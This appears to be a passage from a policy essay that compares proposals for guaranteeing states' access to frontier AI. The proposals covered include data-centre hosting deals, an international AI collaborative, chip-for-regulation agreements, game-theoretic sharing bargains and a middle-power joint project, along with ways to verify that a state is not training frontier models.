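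Forethought suggests that a country could host a developer's data centres in return for guaranteed access. The contract would determine what the host still had after a cutoff. If it let the host take over an agreed share of the chips, and the host had an open-weight model ready to run on them, its hospitals might lose AI service for only a few hours. Without such a clause, the host would have to seize the data centre and then work out how to run it.

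Forethought also suggests buying large stakes in AI companies, supporting American foreign policy, and being ready to turn to China if Washington refuses access. The most forceful option is to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Only a few places, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, have enough of this industry to make the threat, and several of them rely on the United States for their defence. More countries can buy shares, but Ukraine's shares in the Angarsk enrichment centre didn't protect it from a quarrel with Russia.

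Forethought proposes that, at a later stage, allies demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to this, or an ally using the switch without risking a war. A guarantee needs a penalty that the customer could plausibly impose, such as ending its own obligations or withholding payment.

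### An international supplier

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues discuss a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would develop advanced AI, or buy access to it, and distribute it to members. They cite the IAEA fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 as possible inspirations. They also cite Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poorer countries.

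The Collaborative could offer membership, and access to its safe technology, as a reward for joining a wider agreement. For example, a member might have to adopt stricter AI regulation or limit its military AI. Ho and colleagues describe this purpose as more speculative than spreading the benefits of AI.

The Collaborative's ability to resist a cutoff would depend on what it owned. If it bought API access from American companies, the US government could stop the supply to all its members at once. That might be politically harder than cutting off a single country, but the Collaborative would have nothing in reserve. The fuel bank is more independent because it already owns its uranium. To match that, the Collaborative would have to hold model weights and the chips to run them, in a country that no supplier could easily pressure.

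Holding weights would bring back the problem that dangerous capabilities could spread. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest strict security, including limits on moving the weights. They also say the Collaborative may need to exclude states that are likely to want AI for non-peaceful purposes. This test would be much vaguer than the fuel bank's.

### Chips in return for regulation

Two proposals would use advanced chips as the reward for good conduct. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping outsiders from developing high-risk systems. The group could expel a member that broke the rules and cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

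A poorer member might choose cheap access to frontier models, help with adapting them, reserved computing power for inference, investment in its own skills, or cash. O'Keefe wants these states to help shape the offer from the start, partly because many of them think the IAEA's similar programmes have fallen short. He also warns that if the offer is too generous, a state could collect chips and weights and then leave the agreement with them.

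A benefit that ends when the recipient leaves is the safest for the supplier, but it gives the recipient the largest L. The threat of a cutoff enforces the agreement, so the supplier wants a cutoff to hurt, but the more it would hurt, the harder the agreement is to accept. With the illustrative numbers, an offer that leaves the recipient nothing when it ends has to be 83% reliable, while one that leaves a decent fallback has to be only 67% reliable.

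Belfield describes an International AI Agency that would develop common standards and monitor whether countries applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the standards could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Only a handful of countries would need to enforce the agreement, because so few make the chips and the equipment used to make them.

O'Keefe and Belfield would both let members train frontier models if they regulated the work properly, much as states can enrich uranium under safeguards. This should make their proposals easier to accept than a ban, although few members could afford to train such a model. Belfield concedes that his agreement might still look like another unfair division between those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. He expects that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia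 could resent it.

Cutting off new chips takes effect more slowly than cutting off API access. Chips already in the country keep working, though Belfield points out that they fall behind within months or years. The state would have time to negotiate, as buyers of reactor fuel usually do. But one of Belfield's options would remove that protection, because the chips would need certificates regularly renewed from abroad, much like the licences Gomes proposes.

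Another of his options would suit customers better. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a state could run models on them but couldn't connect enough of them for frontier training. That would give the state a fallback in a cutoff that would be much less useful for breaking its promise. Manufacturers would have to set the limit carefully, because the largest models need several closely connected chips even for inference, and developers are learning to train across slower connections.

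Neither proposal gives the customer much help if a supplier breaks its word. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA can inspect and report but not punish. Its Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so an AI agency built the same way could act against customers but hardly ever against the two main suppliers.

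### Checking that a state is not training

If a state renounced frontier training, the supplier would want to verify that it had kept its promise. The agreement would first have to define which training runs count as frontier. Governments have often classified training runs by the amount of computing they use, and Belfield takes 10^26 operations as the common threshold for extra scrutiny.

A well-run Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 chips busy for about 290 days, or 1,000 chips for nearly eight years. A small hidden cluster is therefore of little use for training at this scale. Newer chips are faster, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of chips they treat as a concern.

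Frontier training now far exceeds that threshold. A project big enough to compete could need five or six gigawatts of electricity, as much as several nuclear power stations produce, so it would be much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant.

A known data centre is the harder problem, because the same chips can train a model or serve one. Belfield would start with random audits and a registry of advanced chips. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The puzzle would reveal nothing about the data on the chip. This works best for chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip serving a hospital would also be busy, so the auditor would need other evidence to distinguish it from one that is training a model.

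A chip's response time can also show whether it has moved. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so responses from a chip smuggled from Europe to China would reach a European auditor noticeably late.

Gomes proposes that inspectors supplement the chips' automatic records with scheduled reviews, and that the response to a violation escalate in steps. Gradual escalation would matter to a state that relied on the same agreement for its AI supply, because it shouldn't lose its tax system over one missing record. O'Keefe regards verification as an open question and doubts that anyone yet knows how well chip controls would withstand a determined government.

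Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would leave a gap. A state could train an open-weight model further, or distil a foreign model, with far less computing power than the threshold. It might then gain an ability that worried the supplier without breaking its promise. Closing the gap would require testing the models that a state uses, including those in its defence ministry, and few governments would agree to that.

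### When would a leader keep sharing?

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to study a bargain in which a leading state shares some of its AI knowledge and a rival stops racing. The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of knowledge. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν and an accident with probability φ. An accident lowers both states' payoffs by λ, whoever caused it.

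Each discovery is worth α per period. The leader keeps all of α until the other state has the discovery too, and then they split it. Every new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in each later period, and the other state loses κ.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends for good and each goes back to acting in its own interest.

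Stafford and Trager find that a deal is sometimes, but not always, easiest when the laggard is far behind. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up even though the leader shares nothing. If they are worth more, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is. The leader may then be willing to share only while the laggard is close enough to threaten it, and the laggard will accept only if it isn't too close to winning.

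In one of their examples, research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten is transformative. A leader researching alone would therefore need 25 periods on average. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The results depend on how many discoveries separate the two states:

| Gap | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 | Both keep the bargain |
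| 3 or more | The leader stops sharing |

Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. If the penalty for losing is only 1, no gap will sustain cooperation, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

The bargain can hold even when monitoring is poor. A laggard that can research in secret may still prefer not to if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. A supply guarantee could similarly promise models by fixed dates, since a customer can check whether a model arrived by 1 July even if it can't tell whether the company is holding back its best one.

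Stafford and Trager also compare sharing knowledge with paying the laggard. Payments sometimes work, but they can unravel because the gap keeps growing. Suppose the leader will stop paying once it is five discoveries ahead, since the laggard can no longer catch up. At four ahead, the laggard expects this, so it resumes its research while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn, so it stops paying at three, and so on back to the beginning. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard never loses its ability to race.

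They mention API access in a footnote as another way to compensate the laggard, but don't include it in their model. It seems closer to payment than to shared knowledge. The customer gets useful answers but learns little about how to train an AI model, so its threat to resume racing weakens each year. Unlike payment, though, API access earns the supplier money. A company therefore has a commercial reason to keep selling even to a customer that can no longer compete, but the company's government may give that reason little weight.

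The model includes only two states, treats knowledge as a single quantity, and leaves out sabotage and war. Its most useful lesson for a customer is that a promise is easier to trust when the supplier would lose something by breaking it, and that access without weights gradually reduces what the supplier would lose.

### Do middle powers have anything to give up?

In his case for importing AI, Leicht argues that no country other than the United States and China has enough money, chips, energy and talent to reach the frontier. If he is right, a middle power that promises not to train frontier models is giving up something it would never have had, and a supplier has little reason to offer anything in return. Stafford and Trager's distant laggard is in the same position, and it receives nothing when it drops out.

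If such a state's own models would be worth 30 and cost 40, it shouldn't build them whatever the supplier does, so its alternative is to avoid depending on foreign AI, which counts as zero. In the starting case, it should rely on the supplier if r is at least 200/300, or 0.67. It will therefore accept a less reliable supply than a state that could build its own models would, and the supplier can offer it one.

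The main reply is that several countries might manage together what none could manage alone. The June cutoff made Leicht (2026) less confident that allies could rely on American AI, and a few days later he worked out in *The Moonshot* what such a joint effort would take. In his plan, the European Union, Canada and Australia would form the core. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unlikely to join reliably at first because of their ties to the United States, but he would invite them later.

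Leicht estimates that the project would cost $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is around half a percent of the core members' combined economic output. Of the total, $275–300 billion would pay for about 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them, and perhaps $25 billion would buy the useful parts of existing AI companies. Governments have spent more in emergencies, but these governments would be paying for a product that might arrive late or not work well. Leicht says his numbers could be off by a lot, and he expects some readers to take the price as proof that the project can't be done.

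The United States could also try to stop the project by restricting chip sales, or by offering one member large data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht would therefore have members commit most of their money and other resources irrevocably. Countries outside the core could pay for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full voting rights. They would then face the same questions about relying on Europe that Europe now faces about relying on the United States.

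A member's access after a quarrel would depend on where the weights and chips were. Leicht would spread the data centres across several countries, which protects against one host seizing everything. A member that fell out with the rest could keep running the current model if it had a copy of the weights and enough chips.

Falling training costs may also make a weaker state's promise more valuable. Ho and colleagues consider a future in which training becomes so cheap that many actors can build dangerous models. A country that can't match this year's best model might be able to build an equally capable one several years later. A supplier that fears a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, may therefore want a promise from that country now. The promise would have to name the ability, because a promise to stay away from the frontier would stop covering that ability once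 the frontier moved on.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also suggests that weaker states can benefit from the bargaining power of stronger ones. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of weapons. Several countries objected and insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology. American intelligence had judged these countries capable of building a bomb within a decade. According to Stafford and Trager, the superpowers revised the treaty starting in late 1967 to meet such demands. The resulting promise of access covered every party to the treaty, including those with no prospect of building a bomb.

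On balance, the objection is right about most individual countries. Kenya or Portugal can't expect much in return for not training a frontier model. They have a better chance if they bargain as part of a group, or offer something suppliers want more, such as electricity, sites for data centres, a large market or help in enforcing export controls.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who can stop supply | Who judges eligibility | What the state gives up | How anyone checks | What remains after a cutoff |
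|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing | The giver | Usually the giver | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Skills, data, chips and money already received |
| Import contracts | The company or its government | The company and its government | Money | No renunciation to check | Other suppliers and any local model |
| Data centres for access | The company or its government | The company and its government | Sites and electricity | No renunciation to check | Chips, if the host can run them |
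| Frontier AI Collaborative | Its host, or its suppliers' governments | The members | Perhaps some military AI | Not specified | Little, unless members hold weights |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies | The members | Unregulated frontier AI | Inspections, peer review and intelligence | Any benefits the state can keep |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The chip-producing countries | An international agency | Unregulated frontier AI | Chip registry, audits and on-chip controls | Existing chips, unless they need foreign certificates |
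| Middle-power project | Host countries; chip suppliers for new equipment | The founding members | Money and some national control | Members' own oversight | Weights and chips on the member's soil |

### Terms that would make dependence safer

A guarantee could improve a state's position by making a cutoff less likely or less harmful. Promises alone can do only a little to make one less likely. A government that thinks its security is at stake may break an agreement, and the United States applied its 1978 nuclear export law to a fuel agreement it had made with India in 1963. Still, a promise from the supplier's government would be worth more than one from the company, because breaking it would damage that government's credibility with other customers.

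The agreement should state the grounds for stopping supply and let someone other than the supplier decide whether they apply. Published criteria would be better than the list of "trusted partners" that diplomats discussed at the G7, since a country can't know in advance what would keep it on such a list. The supplier would still need to act at once against an attack in progress, so it could suspend the accounts involved and justify the decision to an outside panel within days. The rest of the country would keep its access.

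The June cutoff arose from an alleged fault in the model, so criteria for customers' conduct wouldn't have prevented it. A sensible supplier wouldn't promise never to withdraw a dangerous model, but it could promise to keep the previous one running, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8. This would cost the supplier fairly little and would spare most ministries the worst of the loss, if they had tested their software with the older model.

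For other cutoffs, advance notice may be the most valuable term. Suppose a year's warning would let the state in the starting case move enough of its work elsewhere to halve its loss, from 200 to 100. It could then accept an r of 0.75 instead of 0.83. A local reserve of chips with an open-weight model would reduce the loss further and wouldn't depend on the supplier keeping its word. The supplier might help pay for the reserve if the chips were unsuited to large training runs.

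A state that has given up training should also be free to resume it if the supplier breaks the agreement. That right would mean little if the state had lost all its engineers by then, so the agreement should allow research and training runs below an agreed limit. Stafford and Trager likewise accept that a laggard might continue related research, as long as it didn't come too close to the forbidden technology. The supplier would have to tolerate a customer that could one day compete with it, but the customer would have a reason to believe the supplier would keep its promise.
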